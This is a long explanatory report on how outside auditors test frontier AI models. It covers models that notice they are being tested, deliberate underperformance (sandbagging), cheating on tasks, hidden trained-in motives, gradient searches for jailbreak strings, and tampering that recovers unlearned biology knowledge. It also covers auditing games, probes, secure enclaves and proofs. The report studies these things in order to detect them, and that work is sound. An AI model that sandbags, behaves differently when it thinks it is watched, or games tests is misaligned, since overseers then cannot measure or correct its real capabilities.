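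This is evidence of what models can do when researchers ask them directly. The evidence conflicts on whether models use this ability unprompted and whether it changes what they do. *EvalDetectBench* cites Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7, the report published alongside that model, as one of several works in which changing the activations linked to test awareness also changed safety-relevant behavior. But *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which only five of 25 models changed how often they complied with requests by more than 1% depending on what they believed about being observed, and another in which awareness that models stated openly had little effect on their behavior.

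Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, used OpenAI's own data to compare how AI agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in tests and in similar situations in real use. All six models did worse in the tests, which complicates the usual worry that models behave better when they think someone is watching. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for made a large one, and the correct purpose and a false purpose moved the results in opposite directions. The gaps were largest in the models that most often stated a wrong guess about the purpose.

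A small experiment with Anthropic's models fits this pattern. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a LessWrong post, peralice (2026) used a task that tempts a model to cheat and added one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring "agent behaviour". Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. An auditor who ran only the version with the added line would have reported 7% for Fable 5.2 and missed the 34% rate without it. The line also hints at what is being measured, as well as revealing that the task is a test. Fable 5.2 did exploit a flaw in a task from an ordinary coding benchmark, which nobody had designed as a temptation. The post describes a couple of days' work and calls its results very tentative, and the main figures come from a single task, so they don't give a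 general rate.

Auditors therefore can't just assume that test results are too flattering and mark them down. It is more useful to run the same task under several descriptions, including a misleading one, and publish the spread of results. If the results barely change, the model's guess about the purpose probably matters little for that task. Li and colleagues also recommend publishing how easily models can recognize each test, which an outsider can measure through an ordinary account.

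Reading a model's written reasoning for signs of suspicion is less dependable. A model may recognize a test without writing that down, so the absence of such remarks proves little. In pre-release tests, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has been tracking the properties of models that let people catch an agent misbehaving. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of those properties are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

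Test results can be compared with a model's behavior in real use, and OpenAI has begun to directly track the gap between the two. An outside auditor usually can't, because the conversations are private and the company holds them. An unreleased model has no such conversations yet. One workaround takes real conversations with an older model, removes the last reply and has the new model write it instead. But when Li and colleagues replaced up to nine messages this way, the original model's style still affected whether other models classified the conversation as real use. They suggest starting from conversations with a model of the same family. Developers have plenty of these, but outsiders have to collect them from public sources.

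### Deliberate underperformance

A model might also do worse on purpose in a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. Suppose a model could correctly answer 80% of a set of questions about making pathogens but gives wrong answers to half of those. It scores 40%, and its results look like those of a weaker model. A high score on such a test is good evidence that the model has the ability, but a low score may mean either that it lacks the ability or that it was sandbagging.

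Models have deliberately underperformed on tests both when told to and when only given a reason to. *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (Apollo Research, 2024) reported that several models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, deliberately did worse on arithmetic questions after reading that high scores would trigger "unlearning", a procedure for removing abilities, although nobody had told them to underperform. It is less clear whether models do this without such a cue. *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a summary of AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report by the law firm CMS, says the institute found that models could sometimes underperform strategically when prompted to, but had no evidence yet of models attempting it spontaneously. That finding dates from December 2025, several generations of models ago, and testers may have missed cases because successful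 strategic underperformance is by definition hard to see. In the same month, AISI published an auditing game that tested ten methods of detecting it.

Answers alone can reveal some crude cases of deliberate underperformance. On questions with four options, random guessing will get about 25% right. A model that gets only 10% of a few hundred questions right must be identifying many of the correct answers in order to avoid them. Psychologists use the same reasoning to catch people who fake memory loss. This check will miss a model that deliberately scores about 25%.

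An auditor can also give the model reasons to try harder, rephrase the task to look like ordinary work, or repeat it. If a model hides an ability in 90% of attempts, independently each time, twenty attempts have an 88% chance of including at least one in which it doesn't. Repeating the task doesn't help if the model hides the ability every time.

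## What access to weights, gradients and training data adds

If a model hides an ability in every test, better prompts may never reveal it. An auditor with direct access to the model can use gradients to search for inputs that make the model fail, change its activations as it runs, fine-tune it, or look for traces of the ability in its internals. Company records also provide evidence, and for some audit questions they are the only source.

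### Searching with gradients

Suppose an auditor wants to find a string of 20 words that makes a model give a forbidden answer, and the model has a vocabulary of 50,000 words. There are a million ways to change one word of a draft string, so trying them all by query takes a million queries for a single step. With the weights, the auditor can put in the draft and the unwanted answer, and one gradient calculation estimates how much each of the million changes would help. The auditor tests the most promising few hundred, keeps the best and repeats. What comes out is an input that makes the model fail or, after a long search, some evidence that such inputs are hard to find. (The testing step is necessary because gradients describe tiny changes, and swapping one word for another is a jump.)

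These searches often produce strings that look like gibberish, which human testers would be very unlikely to try. An auditor without the weights can get part of the benefit by running the search on a model with public weights and trying the results on the target model. Casper and colleagues point out that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were found this way. But if such an attack fails, the auditor learns little, because the search was fitted to a different model.

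An auditor can also change the activations directly instead of changing the input. In the toy hiring model, adding 0.3 to the activation *h* raises the applicant's score from 3.4 to 4.0, exactly as changing the name would. In a language model, the auditor looks for a small shift, spread over thousands of activations, that leads to a harmful answer. Casper and colleagues argue that some hidden failures are easier to find this way, because activations represent concepts more abstractly than words do and one shift can cover many phrasings. A model that withstands such shifts has passed a hard test, but a failure is harder to interpret because there may be no text that would put the model into that state.

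### Fine-tuning as a test

Developers sometimes use unlearning to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model. The auditor then has to find out whether the knowledge is gone or just no longer appears in the model's outputs.

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) applied eight unlearning methods to a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to remove biology knowledge that people could misuse. They saved several versions along the way, which gave them 65 models. They ran eleven attacks on each model, five that changed only the input and six "tampering" attacks that changed activations or weights. The scores below are for the best version from each method on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, where guessing gets about 25%.

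| Model | Before any attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no unlearning | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting, the method with the best overall score | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Six other methods | 24–32% | 27–39% | 57–71% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

An auditor who could change only the model's inputs would have concluded that representation rerouting worked almost perfectly. Two of the five input attacks already used gradients, so the extra recovery came from changing the model rather than from better prompts. The method in the last row resisted tampering, but the resulting model could barely write fluent text.

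The fine-tuning attacks took at most 16 rounds of weight adjustment and 128 examples, and a single round raised the score by over 25 points for six of the eight methods. Although some of the examples were biology papers, fine-tuning seems unlikely to have taught the subject afresh, because there were so few examples and no unlearned model in the table rose above 71%, about what the original model scored.

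Che and colleagues also tested whether tampering with a model can help predict the effect of future prompt attacks. The better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much as the best input attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute then supplied an input attack that it had kept secret from most of the team, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models. An auditor can therefore treat a fine-tuning result as a cautious estimate of what a future prompt might extract, but not as a guaranteed upper limit.

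It may also be far too cautious. The relevant score for representation rerouting depends on how people will get access to the model. If they can download the weights, or might steal them, it is 66%. If they can only send queries, 66% shows how much knowledge remains in the model and 28% shows how much of it known prompts can extract. All of these results come from one model with 8 billion weights, and larger models may behave differently. *TamperBench* (2026) has since gathered tampering attacks and defenses into a common toolkit. It sensibly measures a model's general ability after tampering as well as its willingness to answer harmful requests, because a model that complies but is no longer capable is much less dangerous.

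### Reading activations

The simplest tool for reading a model's internals is a probe. The auditor collects activations from examples with known labels, such as honest and dishonest statements, and fits a formula that separates them:

score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*

Here the *h*s are activations, and the fitting procedure chooses the *w*s and *b*. For a new input, the probe computes a dishonesty score from the activations.

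Casper and colleagues apply this idea to their example of a model that might adjust its answers to a user's politics. If no classifier can tell from the activations whether the user is conservative or liberal, that is stronger evidence against the bias than any number of matching answers, although a classifier may also fail because it is too crude. Finding a classifier that succeeds would prove less, because a model may represent a user's politics without using the information.

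A probe finds only what the auditor thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders, another common tool, break activations into a long list of features, which a person or another model then has to interpret. In May 2026 Anthropic published a tool that produces sentences instead. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model together. The first turns an activation into a short text, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Their measure of success is

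1 − (average squared rebuilding error) / (variance of the activations)

A score of 0 means the text is no more useful for reconstructing the activation than always guessing the average, and a score of 1 means the reconstruction is perfect. The trained tools scored 0.6 to 0.8.

This lets auditors look for suspicions that a model does not write down. In a test of whether Claude Opus 4.6 would take destructive actions while coding, the explanations showed signs that the model recognized the test in 16% of cases, although its written output never said so. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark, and below 1% in real conversations. Rewriting the tests to be more realistic lowered the readings, as expected if the tool is detecting real awareness.

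But the training rewards accurate rebuilding, whether or not the tool's claims are true. The tool often invents details about the text in front of the model, such as a quotation that isn't there. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about broad themes were right more often than specific ones, and that claims recurring over several neighboring words were more likely to be true. They could check this only for claims about the text, because nobody has an independent record of a model's reasoning to compare the other claims with. For those, they look for confirmation by other methods.

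### A contest over hidden abilities

AISI tested several of these methods together in a contest between two teams of three or four people, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). The red team prepared five models. Two of them underperformed on certain tests unless the input contained a secret trigger, which let the organizers confirm that the models had the ability. The other three did not underperform, but the red team gave two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to attract suspicion. The blue team had to identify which models were underperforming, and on which tests.

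In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could use prompts, transcripts and activations, but not gradients or fine-tuning. It classified only one of the five models correctly, while calling all five honest would have been right about three.

One deliberately underperforming model, Cedar, imitated a smaller model's actual answers, so its mistakes looked natural. The blue team named it as the only model fit for release. The team was also 95% confident that Yew, an honest model, was underperforming on purpose. Yew was a copy of the small model the team used as its trusted reference, with added layers that did nothing. The team had expected a more capable model and mistook Yew's ordinary weakness for deceit.

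Probes for deception did better. They correctly gave Cedar high scores across many tests. But their scores also rose whenever a model used double negatives, and the blue team didn't trust them enough to change its verdict.

In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune. For each model it tested, it trained the model on one correctly solved question and checked whether the score jumped. The team's confidence that Cedar was underperforming rose from 25% to 96%. It still classified only two of the five models correctly, partly because it had no time to run the method on the hacking test where the other underperformer, Oak, was hiding its ability. Later analysis found that training on one example would have raised Oak's score on that test by about 35 points.

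Fine-tuning also improved honest models, one of which gained ten points on science questions. Most models became nearly perfect at tic-tac-toe, because the opponent always played the same moves and the training example gave away a winning sequence. Oak's 35-point jump overstated how much it was hiding, since the secret trigger raised its score by only 13 points. Fine-tuning is therefore better for measuring an ability than for proving that a model was hiding it. The measurement is enough for most safety decisions, so an auditor can report the score after fine-tuning without explaining why the earlier score was lower.

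The test involved one blue team and two underperforming models built from the same original model, so the results don't give general detection rates. The red team trained the models to underperform, as a dishonest developer might, and underperformance that arose by accident could be easier or harder to find. The rules also favored internal methods in one respect, because they barred the red team from training its models to defeat probes. In an earlier trial with simpler models, black-box methods detected one of two underperforming models in 40 person-hours, with no false positives.

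### Finding hidden motives and behaviors

In another game, which Anthropic has used more than once, researchers gave a model a single hidden motive, to do whatever would score well in training. This produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found the motive in the first contest, which Samuel Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. The team that failed had only black-box access and no training data.

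The losing team lacked both white-box access and the training data, so that result does not prove the value of white-box access alone, though it is often cited as proof. Later experiments with automated auditors suggest that the data mattered a great deal. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors using earlier interpretability tools won the game by tracing the model's odd habits to the training documents that had caused them. When Anthropic withheld the training data, automated auditors found the motive less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. With the new activation-to-text tool, they found it 12% to 15% of the time. The gain matters because a harmful motive need not come from any identifiable set of documents, but the auditors still failed in at least 85% of attempts.

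A contest with one model can't show which tools work in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models. They chose 14 behaviors, including flattery, inventing citations and a secret preference for Russia's interests. They used two methods to train each behavior into the models and two more to train the models not to confess it. An automated investigator running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. A run counted as a success if any of the investigator's ten final guesses named the behavior.

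The auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone. The three best tools, at 58.0%, 53.2% and 51.6%, were all black-box. In these tools, a helper model wrote many varied prompts that made the target continue a raw text, write the user's next message, or continue a response whose opening the auditor had written. An ordinary chat window allows none of these methods, so even "black-box" auditors need more than a consumer account.

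White-box tools raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confessing, but lowered it by nearly four points on models with the stronger training. Steering activations toward honesty had the lowest success rate, 22.3%, because it led models to confess to faults they didn't have, which the investigator then pursued. No tool, white-box or black-box, improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points on the hardest group, models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training.

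The investigator, Haiku 4.5, was responsible for part of this failure. In two thirds of the runs where it had the text-completion tool without the helper, it never used the tool. Haiku 4.5 was a small model even when the study appeared, and a stronger investigator might get more out of noisy internal evidence. On the other hand, models trained to have one narrow behavior tend to contain clear internal traces of that training, which should have made the white-box tools look better than they would in a real audit.

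Whether white-box tools helped depended on the behavior. One set of models was skeptical of AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific legislation. The investigator found this in one of 16 runs with chat alone, and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, which revealed features related to regulation that the investigator could then ask about. It succeeded in 14 runs with a tool that describes activations in words, and in 15 with each of two black-box tools. For models that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, none of the white-box tools helped, but the tool that made the model write the user's next message worked in 15 of 16 runs on one version. In those messages, users said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator followed up on that.

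A wide range of prompts is hard to beat for finding out what a model does, provided the behavior shows up in its answers. The case for white-box tools is stronger when auditors want to know why a model behaves as it does, or what it can do but doesn't.

### Data, code and documents

Some questions are about the company's conduct, and no amount of work on the model will settle them.

An auditor with access to the training data can search it for test questions and score the model separately on those that aren't there. The model's output alone may not show whether it memorized an answer or worked it out. Suppose a model gets 80% on a test of 1,000 questions, but 300 of them were in its training data and it answered 294 of those correctly. On the other 700, it got 506 right, or 72%. Even that score may overstate how well the model does on new questions, because a search for matching text can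 miss questions that were reworded or translated. In the FrontierMath affair, the public had only OpenAI's word that it hadn't trained on the problems, which an auditor with the training data could have checked.

Training data can also show whether a developer used personal records or copyrighted books without permission, though a court would have to decide whether that use was lawful. Casper and colleagues cite researchers who found hateful material and child sexual abuse content that earlier checks had missed in widely used training datasets. Those datasets were open, but an auditor can examine a secret one only if someone grants access.

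An auditor can find a skipped test using only documents, by listing the tests that the company's safety framework requires before release and looking for a dated result for each. If a model went on sale on March 1 and the report on its biological risks is dated March 20, the company broke its own rule, regardless of the results. Incident logs show when the company first knew of a failure. Internal test reports also save effort by letting the auditor concentrate on what the company left out. If a report says the company fixed a flaw, the auditor can compare the model versions from before and after the fix.

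Auditors can use source code to check how a company filtered its training data, or whether a safety filter it advertises is switched on. Code is less useful for verifying a language model's performance, because the model's behavior depends mostly on its weights. Google, lobbying on the European Union's AI Act in 2021, wrote that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as input-output auditing. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated, though it has some force for language models.

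Because the company keeps these records, a missing test report may mean that nobody ran the test or that nobody handed over the report. The auditor can check the records against computing bills, staff interviews and the model itself. Anthropic staff used both the model and its training data to find out why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to questions in English. The activation-to-text tool suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker, and staff then found training examples in which the question had been translated into English but the answer had been left in the original language. Searching all the training data without that clue would have been slow.

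### How far to trust internal evidence

Nobody can yet explain a large model completely from its internals. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues wrote that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to narrower, practical problems. Anthropic's team described a similar shift a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that reading activations is becoming more urgent because newer models such as Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Anthropic already runs monitors based on activation-to-text tools, but the team says these tools are not reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. The team has full access to the models and an incentive to present its own work favorably, so an outside auditor with a few weeks should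 not expect more reliable results.

Progress on the tools is also hard to measure. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested tools that turn a model's activations into text on auditing tasks, such as detecting when a model had made something up without saying so. The tools improved on every task early in training, but got worse at some with longer training. An auditor therefore can't assume that the version trained longest is the best.

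Internal evidence can also make a report look better supported than it is. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026), audit reports cited an average of 10.1 pieces of evidence when internal evidence was available, against 3.9 with black-box evidence. When the researchers shuffled the internal evidence as a control, the reports still cited an average of 9.7. More citations were to be expected because the internal packages held about six times as many items, but a reader could hardly have distinguished real evidence from shuffled evidence by the number of citations. An auditor who relies on a probe or a translated activation should report how often the tool raises a false alarm on a model known to be sound.

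### Which questions need which access

The table lists the minimum access needed for a useful answer. Where it lists fine-tuning or activations, de facto white-box access is enough, so the auditor does not need a copy of the weights.

| Audit question | Least access needed |
|---|---|
| Does a hiring tool select one group less often? | Black-box, plus records of real applicants |
| Does a chatbot show a harmful behavior in its answers? | Black-box, preferably with control over the format of the conversation |
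| Has unlearning removed dangerous knowledge? | Fine-tuning |
| Does a low score reflect a real lack of ability? | Fine-tuning on a few correct examples |
| Did the model recognize a test without saying so? | Activations, with confirmation by another method |
| Why does the model behave as it does? | Activations and training data |
| Did test questions, personal data or unlicensed works enter training? | Training data |
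| Did the company run the tests it promised and act on known incidents? | Documents and staff, with no access to the model |
| Is the model free of deliberate backdoors? | No inspection of a finished model can settle this in general; the auditor would have to check the training itself |

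## Why developers restrict access and how it can be given safely

A developer may refuse to let an auditor fine-tune its model because it has something to hide, or because it wants to protect property that took years and a lot of money to build. How much caution is reasonable depends on what the auditor has asked for.

### What developers stand to lose

The weights are usually the most valuable asset. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) puts the cost of training the most advanced commercial models in the tens of millions of dollars. A thief who copies the weights gets the model without paying for that training, can remove its safeguards by fine-tuning, and can share the result. The developer can't recall the copied file the way it can close a misused account or change a stolen password.

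Trade secrets can leak even if the developer never releases the model's weights. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a rival that learns one good technique saves a lot of money. Fairly limited access can reveal some of these secrets, such as the width of a language model's last layer, which is the number of activations it produces. The model multiplies this list of activations by fixed weights to get a score for every word in its vocabulary. If the list has 4,000 entries, at most 4,000 sets of scores can be independent, and any further set is a combination of those. Someone who can see complete scores can therefore find the width by counting the independent sets.

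Training data may include users' posts and messages, which privacy law can prevent a company from handing over. Bucknall and colleagues also mention a less creditable motive, that secrecy helps a company defend itself against copyright claims.

Audit findings can be dangerous too. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that test transcripts may include information about specific pathogens or ways around a safeguard. Evaluators also often need a version of the model that doesn't refuse harmful requests, which a malicious evaluator could use to plan a cyberattack.

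| Asset | Main reasons to restrict it | If it leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Theft and misuse | Anyone with a copy can run or alter the model, permanently |
| Architecture, training methods, source code | Trade secrets | Rivals learn the method but still have to train a model |
| Training data | Users' privacy, collection costs, legal exposure | The developer cannot make personal data private again |
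| Details of safeguards | Misuse | Attackers benefit until the developer changes the safeguards |
| Account on a version without refusals | Misuse and reputation | The developer can close the account |
| Internal test reports | Hazardous details, embarrassment, liability | Redacting the reports beforehand limits the damage |

Every kind of access also takes staff time, because someone has to set up accounts, answer questions and watch for leaks, and the people who can do this are usually busy. The European Union's code of practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got about a week. A longer test can delay a release, and its results may not apply to the released model if the developer keeps changing the model while evaluators work on an earlier version.

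Soder and Oueslati (2025), in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, reply that EU law already requires outside assessment of syringes and boilers, and yearly audits of the largest online platforms despite their sensitive technology. They want the EU's AI Office to accredit assessors so that developers have reason to trust the people they give access to. These precedents are good evidence that companies can tolerate auditors, but weaker evidence that developers can safely share model weights, because a thief could run stolen weights without having to build the model, whereas stolen boiler plans still leave the boiler to be built.

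### Google's argument about source code

The 2021 draft of the AI Act would have let market surveillance authorities demand source code. Google argued that year for input-output audits instead. Other companies also objected. The *Joint Letter on AI Proposal* (2021), an industry letter published by the Polish business association ZPP, called the requirement disproportionate as drafted.

The argument against forced disclosure is strongest when it is limited to code. A language model's behavior depends mostly on its weights, so forcing a company to reveal its code could expose a trade secret and give the authority little information about how well the model performs.

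But the comparison leaves out most of the alternatives. An authority could ask for gradients, a fine-tuning job or a search of the training data, none of which is source code or an input-output test. It could also ask for both code and tests, since each provides different information. Casper and colleagues worry that black-box audits will become the legal norm simply because people are used to them. Industry has continued to push against disclosure requirements. *Digital simplification package AI* (2025), by the trade association DigitalEurope, still proposed removing source-code access provisions. Gulf Today's *Google joins EU code for powerful AI models rebuffed by Meta* (2025) reports that Google's Kent Walker warned of "requirements that expose trade secrets" even as the company agreed to sign the EU's code of practice.

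### Running a model without copying it

Most white-box tests use the weights but don't require the auditor to possess them. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, fills 2 terabytes. An audit that returns a thousand scores of four bytes each sends out 4 kilobytes, or one part in 500 million. If the developer caps the size of what leaves its servers, no auditor can smuggle out the whole file, however clever the test code is. (The cap does much less for trade secrets, since the width of a layer is a single number.)

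The simplest way to give auditors deeper access safely is through a research interface. The model stays on the developer's servers, and the auditor sends requests such as "return the gradient of this answer with respect to this input" or "train on these 128 examples and let me query the result". This is the de facto white-box access that Casper and colleagues describe. Developers already sell part of it. OpenAI has let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5, and Charnock and colleagues note that Microsoft's Azure service offered fine-tuning of GPT-4o. Auditors would also need permission to train on harmful examples, which ordinary customers may not get, because tests for hidden dangerous knowledge often depend on such examples.

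Casper and colleagues describe a way to run tests that are not covered by a menu of requests. The developer gives the auditor full access to a mock model that has the same structure as the real one but no valuable content. The auditor writes and debugs the test on the mock model, then submits the code to the developer, who runs it on the real model and returns the results.

The difficulty is deciding which results are safe to return. In the toy hiring model, *h* = 0.5*x* − 0.3*n* and the score is 2*h*. An interface that returned only the gradients of the score would give 1.0 for experience and −0.6 for the name, and many different sets of weights produce those two numbers. If the interface also returned the activation *h*, two queries would reveal all the weights. Setting *x* = 1 and *n* = 0 gives *h* = 0.5, setting *x* = 0 and *n* = 1 gives *h* = −0.3, and dividing the score by *h* gives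 2. Real models are far harder to reconstruct, but Casper and colleagues warn that some combinations of weights and activations could make reconstruction possible. They suggest letting developers object to particular requests and having someone rule on the objections.

An interface also leaves the auditor dependent on the developer, which sees every test and could run it on a different model.

### People inside the building

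Some evidence is easier to examine in person. The developer can put documents or a machine with white-box access in a secure room, search people for devices, and let auditors take out their notes but no files. Charnock and colleagues list other safeguards common elsewhere, including escorts, background checks, accounts that expire, logs of every file opened, and access limited to what each person's task requires.

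Government testers are the most prominent example of vetted outsiders, and their work has been useful to the companies that accepted the risk of giving them access. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI and Anthropic gave American and British government researchers access to their models over about a year, and that the researchers found previously unknown vulnerabilities and attack techniques.

Three older professions have faced the same problem.

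Financial auditors read their clients' private accounts. Their contracts and training require them to keep what they read confidential, and an engagement letter sets the terms for each client. The PCAOB's standards support these obligations, as does the SEC, which can act against anyone who trades on what they learned. AI auditors can sign similar contracts, but no comparable body could end their careers for a leak. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that, without such legal backing, it is unclear whether developers could enforce the rules on visiting auditors as firmly as on employees.

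Penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their computer systems, more closely resemble people who attack AI models to test them. Both produce dangerous findings, and penetration testers agree on rules of engagement before they start. Those rules protect the client well, but the client usually decides which systems the testers may attack, so the arrangement does little to make the testers independent.

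Nuclear inspectors have more independence. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs over 300 inspectors from about 80 countries, who visit facilities whose owners have serious secrets. They work for a public body under international agreements, so the plant operator isn't their client. Nothing similar exists for AI, and creating this system for nuclear material took government action rather than better confidentiality terms.

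Whatever the room's rules, people can remember the secrets they learn there. Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator who reviews several developers could unintentionally pass on what it learns. Casper and colleagues answer that employees may be the greater risk, because developers constantly recruit from each other. Both claims are plausible, because an employee who changes jobs knows far more than a visiting auditor, but an auditor may have current knowledge of several rivals at once. Restricting access can also make evaluations less independent. According to *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the evaluators who get access to copies of frontier weights tend to be those with deep relationships with the developer, such as its own employees.

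### Secure hardware

Auditors have secrets of their own. If a developer sees the test questions, they may end up in the next model's training data, even by accident. Trask and colleagues cite research that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of 31 models. Questions about weapons or hacking may also be dangerous in themselves. Bucknall and colleagues define the conflict with sets. Let *P*ₘ be what the model's owner wants to keep private, *R*ₑ what the evaluator needs from the owner, and *P*ₑ and *R*ₘ the reverse. Both sides have a problem when

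*P*ₘ ∩ *R*ₑ ≠ ∅ and *P*ₑ ∩ *R*ₘ ≠ ∅

Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, describe the old choice: either the evaluator handed over the questions or the developer handed over the weights. In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a way around it. The pilot used a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The non-profit AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on unreleased questions from MLCommons, a group that builds benchmarks, and Singapore's AI safety institute ran a test with its own questions. The procedure works like this:

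1. One party rents a server with a secure chip and starts the agreed software. This party can switch the server off but has no other special powers.
2. The chip calculates a fingerprint of the software and signs it with a key derived from a secret that the manufacturer burned into the chip. This is called attestation.
3. Each party checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one it expects. If they don't match, it sends nothing.
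4. The developer uploads the model and the evaluator uploads the questions, along with any code each needs. The chip encrypts everything in memory.
5. Both parties review the code and approve it. Either may black out proprietary parts, as long as those parts call only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out.
6. The server runs the code and releases the results to whoever the parties agreed should have them.

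OpenMined, the non-profit that wrote the PySyft software, reports in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that neither evaluator saw the model's weights and Google DeepMind saw neither the questions nor the answers. This was progress over an earlier trial, described in OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, in which Anthropic and the UK institute used GPT-2, an old public model, and five public test questions.

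Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead below 5%, citing a 2023 post by Nvidia, which makes the chip. Legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing, so even with an enclave, developers can still object to the staff time required.

The normal guarantee depends on the cloud company and the chip's manufacturer not colluding. In this pilot, Google owned the model, ran the cloud, and supplied the service that signed and verified the attestation. The team also couldn't rebuild Gemini's software entirely from open components, so AVERI could neither inspect all of it nor confine all of it to the agreed list. AVERI knowingly accepted these limits, but it had to rely partly on Google for assurance that the enclave kept the questions from Google. An independent verification service would make the next trial more convincing.

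Model size is another limit. The pilot used a single Nvidia H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, which can hold at most 40 billion weights at two bytes each. A trillion-weight model would need at least 25 such chips with encrypted connections between them, and Trask and colleagues leave that for future work. The evaluators only asked the model questions and read its answers. The design allows both sides to approve code that calculates gradients, but the pilot did not test this.

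Enclaves can solve other access problems. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a prototype, tested on Llama-3.1, that publishes signed results in a public registry so users can check that they are dealing with the audited model and not a substitute. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) puts a language model inside an H100 enclave to process confidential text, while a second model monitors the output. An auditor might use such a system to find out whether any incident report mentions a certain failure without reading the reports, though the answer would depend on how well the model read them. Evaluators can already use this approach in medicine. Mitchell (2026), in *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests*, describes a service that tests medical AI on real patient records without exposing the records or the model's code.

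### Zero-knowledge proofs

Cryptography can replace trust in a chip with trust in mathematics. The developer first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that fixes the weights without revealing them. For each answer it then supplies a proof that

*y* = *F*(*W*, *x*, *r*)

Here *y* is the answer, *W* the committed weights, *x* the prompt and *r* a random seed. *Sable* (2026) specifies that the developer must not choose the seed, since otherwise it could try seeds until the model gave a harmless answer. Anyone can check the proof later without seeing the weights.

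The main obstacle is the time it takes to produce a proof. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an existing system, zkLLM, on Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights. One proof was 183 kilobytes in size and took 388 seconds to make and 2.4 seconds to check. At that rate, proving all 48,048 answers in a paired résumé test like that of Gao and colleagues would take a single machine about seven months.

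An auditor could get most of the benefit by sampling. After the developer commits to all its answers, the auditor picks 100 at random for proof. Proving them takes about 11 hours. If the developer had falsified 5% of the answers, the auditor would have a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) of catching at least one.

Long answers appear to take much longer. *DiFR* (2025) repeats an estimate that a 2,000-token answer (a token is a word or part of one) from a 13-billion-weight model would take 23 days to commit and 18 days to prove. These figures are probably too high. The estimate assumes a new commitment and a separate proof for every token, but a developer can reuse its commitment to the weights, and a model can process a finished answer in one pass.

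Faster methods have drawbacks. The protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI* opens only some of the model's internal values for checking. It takes milliseconds, but its proofs are about 3.4 megabytes and contain some of the actual weights, so a developer would have to limit how many it releases. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer separately, which lets many machines share the work. It needs about 7 kilobytes per layer for layers up to 768 numbers wide, the width of the smallest GPT-2. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) presents a framework meant to support DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights. The framework helps the auditor by keeping the proof's size and checking time constant, but the developer still has to produce the proof.

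These proofs work with whole numbers, while companies usually run models with rounded decimals. *Sable* therefore requires the server to run exactly the whole-number version that the proof describes. If customers get a slightly different version, the proof is valid but applies to a model they are not using.

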